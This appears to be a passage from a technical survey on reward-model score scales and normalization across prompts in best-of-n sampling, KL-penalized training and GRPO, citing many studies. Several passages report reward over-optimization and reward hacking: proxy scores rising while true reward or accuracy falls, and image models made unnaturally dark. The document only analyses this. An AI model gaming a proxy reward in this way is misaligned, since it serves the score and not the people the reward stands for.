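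This favours raw scores only if a point on C is worth as much as a point on A. In each prompt's own standard deviations, the raw policy gains 0.5, 1 and 2, an average of 1.17, while the standardized policy gains 1.32. Each policy therefore does better than the other in the units it was trained to optimize. As explained earlier, standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 could also arise from equal variation in quality and rater noise of 2, 1 and 0.5. In that case, gains in standard deviations measure quality, and training on raw scores wastes divergence on C only because raters agree more about it.

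Best-of-n has the same KL divergence on every prompt, and so does the standardized policy. At 1.84 nats, the divergence of best-of-16, the gain is 2.06 raw points for best-of-16, 2.23 for the standardized tilted policy, and 2.53 for the raw tilted policy. So more than half of the raw policy's advantage over best-of-16 comes from how it distributes the divergence across prompts. Any comparison of the two methods on a plot of average gain against average KL divergence includes this effect.

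For Gaussian prompts and raw scores, the average gain is $\sqrt{2\bar K}$ times the root mean square of the $\sigma_x$, where $\bar K$ is the average divergence. That root mean square is the standard deviation of the centred pool. The centred pool therefore gives the right scale for a KL penalty on raw scores, but not for best-of-n. The uncentred pool gives the wrong value for both, here 2.38 instead of 1.75.

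The tilt can be applied to a sample of responses whatever the distribution of their scores. Aouad and colleagues gave each of 8,192 responses to a prompt a weight proportional to $e^{b\,r}$, normalized the weights to sum to 1 within the prompt, and used them to compute the weighted gold reward and the divergence. Normalizing over all prompts together would be a mistake, because the policy could then raise its average score by shifting weight to prompts with high offsets.

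The effective sample size under this method falls quickly as the KL divergence grows. For Gaussian scores, the weighted sample is equivalent to about $S e^{-2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ equally weighted responses, where $S$ is the number drawn. With 8,192 responses, that is about 150 at 2 nats and 1 at 4.5 nats. The effective sample size is smallest for prompts whose scores vary most, so the estimate is worst on the prompts that contribute most of the gain.

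A trained policy may differ from the ideal one. Gao and colleagues tried several KL penalties in reinforcement learning and found that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

### From proxy gain to true reward

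Suppose true reward and proxy reward are jointly Gaussian within each prompt, with correlation $\rho_x$, and true reward has standard deviation $\tau_x$. A response one proxy standard deviation above the prompt's mean then has an expected true reward $\rho_x\tau_x$ above its mean. Multiplying by the proxy gain in standard deviations gives

$$\text{best-of-}n:\; e_n\,\mathrm{E}_x[\rho_x\tau_x], \qquad \text{tilted policy}:\; b\,\mathrm{E}_x[\rho_x\tau_x\sigma_x].$$

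The proxy's scale appears in the formula for the tilted policy, where it can raise or lower the gain, but not in the best-of-n formula. Suppose true reward has a standard deviation of 1 on A, B and C, and the average divergence of the tilted policies stays at 0.875 nats.

| Correlations on A, B, C | Best-of-16 | Tilted, raw scores | Tilted, standardized scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
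| 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In the top row, the proxy is least accurate on the prompts with the widest scores, and the raw policy uses most of its divergence on those prompts. In either row, multiplying each standardized score by $\rho_x\tau_x$ works best. This turns the score into an estimate of true reward and gains 0.86, but it requires true-reward labels for several responses to each prompt.

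Analysts often have a single correlation computed over all prompts and responses together, which can be badly misleading. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows this using scores from GPT-5, which was prompted to rate responses from 0 to 100 and is not a Bradley-Terry reward model. GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. Three of the responses came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. Each response had a reference quality label that stood in for true reward.

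The correlation between the ratings and the labels was 0.47 over the whole pool and 0.27 after each prompt's means were subtracted from both. Picking the top-rated response achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect selector would have made over a random choice.

About 74% of the variance in the ratings and 81% of the variance in the labels lay between prompts. Together with the two correlations, these shares imply that agreement about responses to the same prompt contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The rest comes from agreement about which prompts have good responses on average, and best-of-n can't use that. Landesberg also proves that a given global correlation is compatible with any captured share from 0 to 100%.

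In the Gaussian model with the same $\rho$ on every prompt, a perfect selector gains $\tau_x e_n$ and the proxy gains $\rho\tau_x e_n$, so the captured share equals $\rho$ for any $n$. Five other judges on a sample of about 500 of the prompts give a rough test of this.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
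| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The within-prompt correlation predicts the captured share to within 6 percentage points for all five, while the global correlation overestimates it every time. The formula also worked on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, even though the labels are just right or wrong and nothing is Gaussian. The within-prompt correlation there was 0.30 and the captured share was 30%. The formula failed in a pilot with four fresh samples from one model per prompt, where the correlation was 0.29 and the captured share was 2%. That is the usual setting for best-of-n, but the pilot's 24 prompts are too few to conclude much.

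Ties are one reason the main result fell short of 27%. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct ratings and gave two responses to the same prompt the same rating 67% of the time. Asking it to compare responses directly recovered some of the lost information. On pairs where the ratings tied but the labels didn't, it picked the better response in about 78% of the comparisons where it made a choice. Most reward models produce finely graded scores, so they should lose less information to ties.

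Landesberg also tested whether rescaling helps. Fitting a non-decreasing curve from ratings to labels raised the five judges' global correlation by 23% on average, but lowered the captured share by only 0.3 percentage points. Such a small change is expected, because the curve can't reorder responses.

The correlation also depends on the candidate responses. Adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt raised the global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured share from 21% to 67%, though the judge was no better at telling the original four apart. A correlation measured on easy comparisons will therefore overstate the gain from sampling one competent policy.

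With a reward model, the within-prompt correlation depends on the proxy's scales even after centring. For the top row of the earlier table, the correlation over the centred pool is 0.42, but best-of-n captures 60% of the possible gain. Prompt C pulls the correlation down because it has the widest spread of proxy scores and the lowest correlation. For the bottom row, the same calculation gives 0.64, although the true figure is also 60%. Computing $\rho_x$ for each prompt and averaging with weights proportional to the spread of true reward, $\tau_x$, gives the right figure in both cases.

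### Averaging curves that rise and fall

The Gaussian model never predicts that true reward will fall if $\rho_x$ is positive. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold rewards in 2022 do allow for it. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial slope under best-of-n, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization bends the curve down. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, except that one value of $\alpha$ worked for all sizes under reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at $d = 0$, so it can't hold for very small divergences.

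From $n = 2$ to $n = 1{,}000$, $e_n$ stays between 1.28 and 1.33 times $d$, so if scores within each prompt are Gaussian, the gain is almost linear in $d$, with $\alpha \approx 1.3\,\mathrm{E}_x[\rho_x\tau_x]$ and $\beta = 0$. The proxy's own gain should also be nearly linear, however much the prompts' scales differ. Gao and colleagues found that a straight line fitted their proxy scores poorly, which suggests that the scores within prompts weren't Gaussian.

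All prompts have the same $d$ under best-of-n. If each prompt follows its own curve with coefficients $\alpha_x$ and $\beta_x$, the average is

$$\mathrm{E}_x\big[d(\alpha_x - \beta_x d)\big] = d(\bar\alpha - \bar\beta d),$$

which has the same form. A good fit to averaged data therefore doesn't show that prompts behave alike. The peak of the average is at $\bar\alpha/2\bar\beta$, which in general differs from the average of the individual peaks.

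For example, two prompts might both have $\alpha = 1$, with $\beta = 0.2$ for the first and $\beta = 0.5$ for the second. The gain on the first, more robust prompt peaks at 1.25, when $d = 2.5$ (about $n = 1{,}400$). The gain on the second peaks at 0.5, when $d = 1$ (about $n = 6$). If both prompts use the same $n$, their average gain peaks at 0.71, when $n$ is about 20. Choosing the best $n$ for each prompt would raise the average gain to 0.88.

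Standardizing true reward moves that peak. If true reward has a standard deviation of 1 on the robust prompt and 2 on the fragile one, dividing by these halves the fragile prompt's weight, and the average now peaks at about $n = 43$. The responses and each prompt's own peak are unchanged. The best $n$ for a set of prompts therefore depends on how much we decide a point of true reward is worth on each prompt.

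Dividing every gold score by the same number has no such effect. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. The scaling multiplies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by the same factor, so it leaves the peak where it was, but it affects how to read the peak's height. If half the variance of the gold scores lies between prompts, a gain of 1 on such a plot is 1.4 times the root-mean-square spread within prompts. Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxy scores separately, to match the gold model's preference probabilities on held-out pairs.

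Averaging over prompts is more complicated for reinforcement learning because each prompt has its own divergence. The averaged curve keeps the logarithmic form if the $d$ values of all prompts grow in fixed proportion to one another, as they do for tilted Gaussian policies, where $d = b\sigma_x/\sqrt{2}$. Otherwise it can have a different shape.

There are theoretical reasons to expect peaks to differ. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison policy on one prompt. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

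$$\frac{C_x}{n} + \varepsilon_x\sqrt{n}.$$

The coverage coefficient $C_x$ is large if the starting policy rarely produces the comparison policy's responses, and $\varepsilon_x$ is the proxy's root-mean-square error over the starting policy's responses. As $n$ increases, the first term falls because the samples are more likely to include a good response, and the second grows because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. The $n$ that minimizes the sum is proportional to $(C_x/\varepsilon_x)^{2/3}$, so a prompt with eight times the coverage coefficient and the same $\varepsilon_x$ has a best $n$ four times as large. Huang and colleagues point out that in practice it may be impossible to know the best $n$ for a given prompt.

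An offset can make this bound too loose to be useful. A proxy that ranks perfectly but scores every response 0.3 too high has $\varepsilon_x = 0.3$, yet best-of-n still picks the best response. A constant shift doesn't change which response is selected, so one can subtract the average error on each prompt before computing $\varepsilon_x$, provided the shifted scores stay within the allowed range.

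The choice of proxy also matters a lot in their experiments. They drew 8,192 answers per question from the small language model Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Compared with picking an answer at random, selecting with a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% in relative terms, and selecting with ArmoRM raised it by 13.1%.

### Peak gain and the number of comparisons

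Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in the peak itself. Their theory puts a ceiling on the gain in true reward of roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the common standard deviation of true reward, $K$ the average KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. It suggests raising the divergence budget in step with $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify 2.3 more nats. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the formula says little about the right budget for any particular $M$.

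To test the dependence on $M$, they trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, averaged the gold gain across prompts for many values of $n$, and took the highest average. This peak uses the same $n$ for every prompt, so it can't exceed the average of the prompts' separate peaks.

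They measured each prompt's gain from its own mean, which removes the offset. They then divided all gold gains by one fixed standard deviation, so prompts with widely spread gold scores still count for more. To plot proxy gains alongside gold gains, they divided each proxy's gains by that proxy's standard deviation over the whole evaluation pool. If that standard deviation includes differences between prompt means, a proxy with large offsets will appear to gain less. The vertical gap between the proxy and gold lines therefore isn't a clean measure of over-optimization.

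The main result doesn't depend on these units. The formula fitted to the peak gain, $a + b'f(M)$, has two free coefficients, so dividing all gains by a constant changes the coefficients but not the quality of the fit. The table gives $R^2$ for best-of-n.

| Proxy | Labels | $f = \sqrt{\log M}$ | $f = \log M$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | always the higher gold score | 0.992 | 0.990 |
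| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 |

Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fits far worse, at 0.57 and 0.80 for the first row. The abstract's range of 97% to 99% covers only the settings without label noise. When noise made 34% of the labels disagree with the gold scores, the fits ranged from 0.947 to 0.963.

The data can hardly separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, because the two functions have a squared correlation of about 0.998 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Paired tests on the evaluation prompts favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, but found no significant difference for the smallest. The results strongly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but only weakly support the square root that the theory predicts.

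They also don't establish that true reward is Gaussian. On the four prompts whose gold scores Aouad and colleagues examined closely, the skew ranged from -0.75 to -0.22. The longer lower tail reduces the gain from selection. For the most skewed prompt, which also had an excess kurtosis of 1.19, a standard correction to the Gaussian formula puts the best of 16 gold scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.77. A fit with a free intercept and slope can compensate for such differences, so it can match the data well even when the gain predicted from $\sigma$ alone is off by a fifth.

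### Right and wrong answers as competing tails

For questions with a correct answer, one can replace the single Gaussian with two. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* models the scores of correct responses to a prompt with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong responses with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct response outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

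Picking the best of two samples is more accurate than taking one if a random correct response usually outscores a random wrong one, which for Gaussian scores means $\mu_c > \mu_w$. With very many samples, the top-scoring response comes from the class with the larger standard deviation, whatever the means. If wrong responses have the lower mean but the larger standard deviation, accuracy therefore rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. If correct responses have the lower mean but the larger standard deviation, accuracy falls at first and then recovers.

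The highest of many Gaussian draws is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. Setting this equal for the two classes gives the logarithm of the turning point $n^*$:

$$\log n^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

Standardizing a prompt's scores leaves $n^*$ unchanged, because an offset cancels in the difference in means and a change of scale multiplies the fraction's numerator and denominator by the same factor.

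Pooling prompts before fitting, however, can inflate $n^*$ so much that an analyst concludes heavy sampling is safe when it is harmful on every prompt. Suppose that on every prompt correct responses score 3 points higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct responses and 2 for wrong ones. Then $n^*$ is 90. Pooling prompts whose offsets have a standard deviation of 1 raises the two standard deviations to 1.41 and 2.24, which brings them closer together, and the fitted $n^*$ becomes about 780. Offsets with a standard deviation of 2 raise it to about 370,000. If prompts with high offsets are also easier, most correct responses come from them, which widens the gap between the class means and raises the fitted $n^*$ further.

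Even when fitted correctly, $n^*$ is only a rough guide to the best $n$. The formula leaves out how often the policy is right, and $\sqrt{2\log n}$ overestimates the maximum of a modest sample. For the same example and a policy that is right half the time, exact calculation gives a peak accuracy of about 87% at around $n = 10$, falling to 79% by $n = 90$. The paper describes $n^*$ as an approximate crossover, not the exact optimum, though the two agreed well in its simulations.

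The conditions for an eventual fall seem to be common. The study sampled 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. In 71% of these combinations, correct responses had a higher mean score and wrong responses had a larger variance. A finite sample may not be large enough to show the fall in all of these cases.

An average over all cases can hide a fall in accuracy on some of them. For one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, overall accuracy rose from 33% at $n = 32$ to 39% at $n = 8{,}192$, while accuracy on the subset that the study classed as reward hacking fell from 16% to 5%.

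Users don't know which responses are correct, so *Tail Competition* proposes fitting two Gaussians to each prompt's scores as they come in and treating the one with the higher mean as the correct class. If the lower Gaussian is wider, sampling stops once $n$ passes the estimated $n^*$. With the same Skywork model and a budget of 8,192 samples, this method raised accuracy on the reward-hacking subset from 5% to 9% and used 28% fewer samples overall, while average accuracy barely changed.

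Fitting each prompt separately keeps offsets and scales from affecting the rule, but a safeguard the paper considers still depends on scale. To avoid mistaking the wrong class for the correct one, the rule would stop only if the two means were at least 1 point apart. On grade-school problems, the wrong answers' scores had a standard deviation of 5.3 for one Skywork model and 1.1 for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, so a 1-point gap is negligible for the Skywork model but substantial for the other. Stating the threshold in units of the prompt's standard deviation would remove this dependence.

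## What group normalization does to scores and to training

The predictions for best-of-n and KL-penalized training treated each prompt's mean and standard deviation as known. Group normalization estimates both from the few responses sampled in one training step, including the response it is standardizing. DeepSeek's researchers introduced the best-known version, GRPO, in 2024 to train language models on mathematics. For each prompt it samples $G$ responses, often 8 or 16, and gives response $i$ the advantage

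$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \bar r)^2.$$

The basic update moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_i \mid x),$$

which makes responses with positive advantages more likely. GRPO also limits how far one step can change a token's probability, and it usually adds a KL penalty outside the advantage.

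If we replace every score of the prompt by $a\,r_i + c$ with $a > 0$, the mean becomes $a\bar r + c$ and the standard deviation becomes $as$. The new advantage is

$$\frac{(a r_i + c) - (a\bar r + c)}{a s} = A_i,$$

so offset and scale both cancel. Suppose four responses to prompt A score 1, 1.25, 1.75 and 2, and four responses to prompt C score -3.5, -2.5, -0.5 and 0.5. Both groups get advantages of -1.26, -0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that GRPO therefore never needs rewards to share a scale across prompts. It also points out a drawback. If two prompts differ only in a detail that should not matter, GRPO never compares their responses, so it can't teach the policy to treat the two prompts alike.

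Normalization also cancels scales that developers set deliberately. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), a correct answer loses up to $\alpha$ points for being long. If all the answers in a group are correct and the penalties are spread evenly between 0 and $\alpha$, the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$ and the shortest answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt 3$ for any $\alpha$. With normalization, responses quickly got shorter and accuracy fell. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) varied the coefficient of an added reward over a tenfold range. The size of the normalized reward showed no trend as the coefficient changed, and training collapsed in every run.

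### A ceiling on every advantage

The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and their squares always sum to $G$. If one advantage is $a$, the other $G-1$ must sum to $-a$, so their squares sum to at least $a^2/(G-1)$. Therefore

$$a^2 + \frac{a^2}{G-1} \le G, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad |a| \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

This is a form of Samuelson's inequality from 1968, which *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) states for any set of numbers. With eight responses, the ceiling is 2.65. A group with seven scores of 0 and one of 10 reaches it, as does one with seven scores of 0 and one of 1,000. Code that divides by $G-1$ in the variance has a ceiling of 2.47, the figure given earlier for a single score one rounding step above seven others. For right-or-wrong rewards, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an advantage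 of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for a correct answer when $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, so a lone correct answer reaches the ceiling.

An outlier also shrinks the advantages of the other responses in its group. In the table, the scores of seven responses have a mean of 0 and a sample standard deviation of 1, and the eighth response scores higher.

| Score of the eighth response | Its advantage | Standard deviation of the other seven advantages |
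| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 2.56 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 2.65 | 0.03 |

If one of the eight responses has an outlying score of 100, the update gives the policy almost no information about which of the other seven is better. If that score is a mistake, the group's useful information is lost as well.

For Gaussian scores we can work out the exact distribution of one advantage. The vector of $G$ centred scores points in a uniformly random direction among those whose entries sum to zero, and dividing by $s$ fixes its length. One coordinate of such a vector satisfies

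$$\frac{A_i^2}{G-1} \sim \mathrm{Beta}\!\left(\frac12,\ \frac{G-2}{2}\right), \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{3(G-1)}{G+1}.$$

| Group size | Largest possible advantage | Kurtosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 2.65 | 2.33 |
| 16 | 3.87 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 7.94 | 2.91 |

With two responses, the advantages are always 1 and -1, so normalization keeps only the sign of the score gap, as Gao, Shi and colleagues observe in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026). With four Gaussian scores, an advantage is equally likely to fall anywhere between -1.73 and 1.73.

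All these distributions have lighter tails than a Gaussian, whereas standardizing against eight separate references gives a heavy-tailed Student t distribution with a kurtosis of 5. With separate references, about 4% of standardized scores lie more than 2.65 from zero, compared with 0.8% for a Gaussian and none when scores are standardized within a group of eight. The tails differ because a large score within the group also increases the standard deviation it is divided by.

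A histogram of logged advantages can't show whether the reward model's scores have a heavy tail, because even scores with infinite variance would give advantages between -2.65 and 2.65. Anyone who wants to study the tail later needs to log the raw scores and prompt identifiers.

### Scoring error when responses barely differ

The ceiling limits the size of an advantage but not how much of it is error. Suppose the true quality of a prompt's responses has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the reward model adds independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The share of the score variance due to error is

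$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.05^2 + 0.2^2} = 94\%.$$

The correlation between advantage and true quality is then only about 0.24. Dividing by $s$ leaves both numbers unchanged for this prompt, but it does harm by increasing the prompt's weight relative to others. Suppose a second prompt has the same scoring error but a true standard deviation of 1, so error makes up 4% of its score variance. If we only centre the scores, the first prompt adds little to the two prompts' combined variance, and error makes up 7% of the total. After division, both prompts count equally and the error share rises to 49%.

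Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this argument for Bradley-Terry reward models in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They conclude that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when rewards are noisy and close together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a related lower limit on the random error in one prompt's normalized update. This limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the limit if nothing else changes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) objects that GRPO also treats all scores within a group as equally reliable.

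The ceiling prevents advantages from exploding in a near-tied group, where their squares sum to $G$ as in any other group. The problem is that the update stays at full size when there is almost nothing to learn. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the sources that incorrectly describe near-ties as making advantages explode, in its case for GRPO.

How much scoring errors affect training depends on whether they repeat. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics and flipped 10% of the right-or-wrong verdicts at random. Across two runs, training kept 91% and 106% of the gain from a perfect checker, while best-of-32 with the same noisy checker kept only 57%. Random flips average out over many groups. A reward model's errors are more of a problem because it gives the same text the same score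 each time. If it overrates long answers, it will do so in every group, and the policy can learn that pattern.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe this in image generation in *Pref-GRPO*. Reward models gave similar images nearly equal scores, and GRPO turned the small gaps into large advantages. With one reward model, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another, the images became over-saturated. They call the cause an "illusory advantage".

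#### The constant in the denominator

Most code adds the small constant $\epsilon$ from earlier to the standard deviation $s$, which multiplies every advantage by $s/(s+\epsilon)$. The default of $10^{-6}$ reported in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* makes almost no difference to the near-tied prompt above, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.21.

A much larger constant, $\epsilon = 0.2$, reduces the sum of squared advantages to 26% of its usual value on the near-tied prompt and to 70% on the other, which lowers the combined error share from 49% to 28%. Group normalization with this constant still cancels a prompt's offset but no longer cancels its scale.

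### Changing or dropping the division

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists subtracting the group mean without dividing by the group standard deviation as one alternative to GRPO's normalization. Dr. GRPO does this and also removes GRPO's adjustment for response length. One version of Hu and colleagues' REINFORCE++ subtracts the group mean and then divides by a standard deviation computed over the whole training batch. The other version needs only one response per prompt, so it has no group mean and subtracts the batch mean instead.

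The table shows what each method does to a response that scores one standard deviation above its prompt's mean in the three-prompt example, assuming the batch and groups are large.

| Subtract | Divide by | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| group mean | group standard deviation (GRPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| group mean | nothing (Dr. GRPO) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| group mean | batch standard deviation | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.51 |
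| batch mean | batch standard deviation | 1.11 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

Dividing Dr. GRPO's advantages by a batch-wide standard deviation rescales them all by the same factor. This makes the overall size of the update independent of the reward model's units but preserves the differences in scale between prompts.

Subtracting the batch mean leaves the prompt offsets in. A response to prompt A that scores one standard deviation below its prompt's mean still gets an advantage of 0.55, because A's scores are high overall. The offsets add noise to the update but don't bias its average, since adding a constant to all of a prompt's advantages contributes zero on average. In this example, 46% of the pooled variance lies between prompts, so the offsets account for 46% of the average squared advantage.

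*GOPO* (2026) replaces the scores in a group with their ranks and keeps every advantage between -2 and 2. Like quantiles, ranks remove the offset and the scale but don't help with near-ties. Ranks also remove the effect of how far an outlier is from the other scores.

### What the update climbs

In a large group, $\bar r$ and $s$ are close to the prompt's true mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ under the current policy. The average update for the prompt is then

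$$\frac{1}{\sigma_x}\,\mathrm{E}\big[(r-\mu_x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\mu_x}{\sigma_x}.$$

This is the gradient of the prompt's mean score, divided by the spread of its scores. *SocialRL* (2026) proves a version for multi-turn conversations and shows that the correction for finite groups shrinks in proportion to $1/G$. In the three-prompt example, a one-point gain in mean score counts for 2 on A, 1 on B and 0.5 on C. As with a KL penalty, whether this weighting is right depends on whether the scales reflect rater consistency or real differences in quality.

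For Gaussian scores, tilting the policy towards high scores does not change $\sigma_x$, so GRPO with an exact KL penalty would settle at the standardized policy from the previous section. If $\sigma_x$ shrinks during training, the reward term grows relative to the penalty.

In general, no fixed objective has GRPO's group-normalized update as its gradient. Suppose training could adjust the mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$ of a prompt's scores separately. The update pushes $m$ with strength $1/v$ and doesn't push $v$. But a function whose slope in $m$ is $1/v$ must also change with $v$, so its gradient can't match the update. The predictions for optimizing a fixed reward, including Gao and colleagues' 2022 curves, therefore describe GRPO only approximately.

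#### Right-or-wrong rewards

When rewards are 0 or 1, group normalization follows the gradient of an objective, because the standard deviation depends only on the success rate $p$. Dividing the gradient of $p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Statisticians use this arcsine transform because it makes the sampling noise of a proportion nearly independent of $p$. A small gain in success rate gets a weight of 2 at $p = 0.5$ and 4.6 at $p = 0.05$ or $0.95$. Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of $p$, so it gives every gain the same weight.

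Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact update for a single group. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the advantages are $(1-k/G)/s$ for correct answers and $-(k/G)/s$ for wrong ones. Substituting these into the update gives

$$s\,\big(\bar g_{\text{right}} - \bar g_{\text{wrong}}\big), \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar g_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over correct and wrong answers. They call this the group-standard-deviation identity. Without the division, $s^2$ replaces $s$. In a group of eight, going from one correct answer to four raises the multiplier from 0.33 to 0.5 under GRPO and from 0.11 to 0.25 under Dr. GRPO.

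Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had answered each problem 64 times. With large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time receive 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. With groups of eight, the shift is smaller because all eight answers to such problems often get the same mark, which makes the update zero. In a simulation with 6,000 one-parameter prompts, the shares were 14.3% under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO.

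In the same simulation, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, while Dr. GRPO reached 0.88. With groups of eight, GRPO's updates are two to three times as large as Dr. GRPO's, so if both methods used the same learning rate, step size could explain some of the difference.

The identity doesn't hold for reward model scores. Multiplying those scores by ten makes $s$ ten times as large but leaves the update unchanged, so $s$ no longer measures how much a group contributes to training. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group whose responses are all right or all wrong gives no update. This would happen for 44% of Big-Math problems at $G = 8$, and DAPO discards such groups and samples replacements. Reward model scores rarely tie exactly, so a group of equally good responses still gets a full-sized update that comes entirely from scoring error.

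#### Bias in small groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, study the groups that remain after training drops those whose answers are all correct or all incorrect. For a problem with a 10% success rate and eight answers per group, the average success rate in the remaining groups is 17.6%. The group mean is therefore too high on hard problems and too low on easy ones. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias. They show that the bias can also occur with continuous rewards between 0 and 1 if training skips groups whose scores are too close together.

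The result applies only to the groups that remain. Over all groups, the average update after subtracting the mean is $(G-1)/G$ times the correct update, and adjusting the learning rate can offset that constant factor. A run that uses every group of reward model scores therefore avoids this particular bias.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation $s$ can also bias training when the reward for a given response is random. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of an event, with the log-probability of the observed outcome as the reward. Suppose the event happens 70% of the time and the model's predictions cluster around 0.7. Raising a prediction by a small amount $\delta$ gains about $\delta/0.7$ if the event happens and loses about $\delta/0.3$ if it doesn't. These balance on average, since $0.7 \times \delta/0.7 = 0.3 \times \delta/0.3$,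 so the model should stay at 0.7. But all predictions in a group face the same outcome, and their rewards are more spread out when the event doesn't happen. Dividing by $s$ makes the gain and the loss equal in size. Higher predictions are then rewarded 70% of the time and penalized by the same amount 30% of the time, so the model drifts towards certainty.

In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239 with division by the standard deviation and 0.002 without it. For Qwen3-4B, trained with four responses per prompt to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, the gap was 0.292 with division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy hardly changed in either test. *AlphaBet* (2026) found the same pattern in a forecasting model, GLM-4.5-Air, trained with either a log-probability reward or the Brier score, which penalizes the squared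 error of a predicted probability. With both rewards, standardization made the probabilities too extreme but left accuracy about the same.

A fixed reward model gives the same response the same score in every group, so this mechanism doesn't apply to it directly. The mechanism could apply if a randomly chosen judge scored each group.

### Training runs with and without the division

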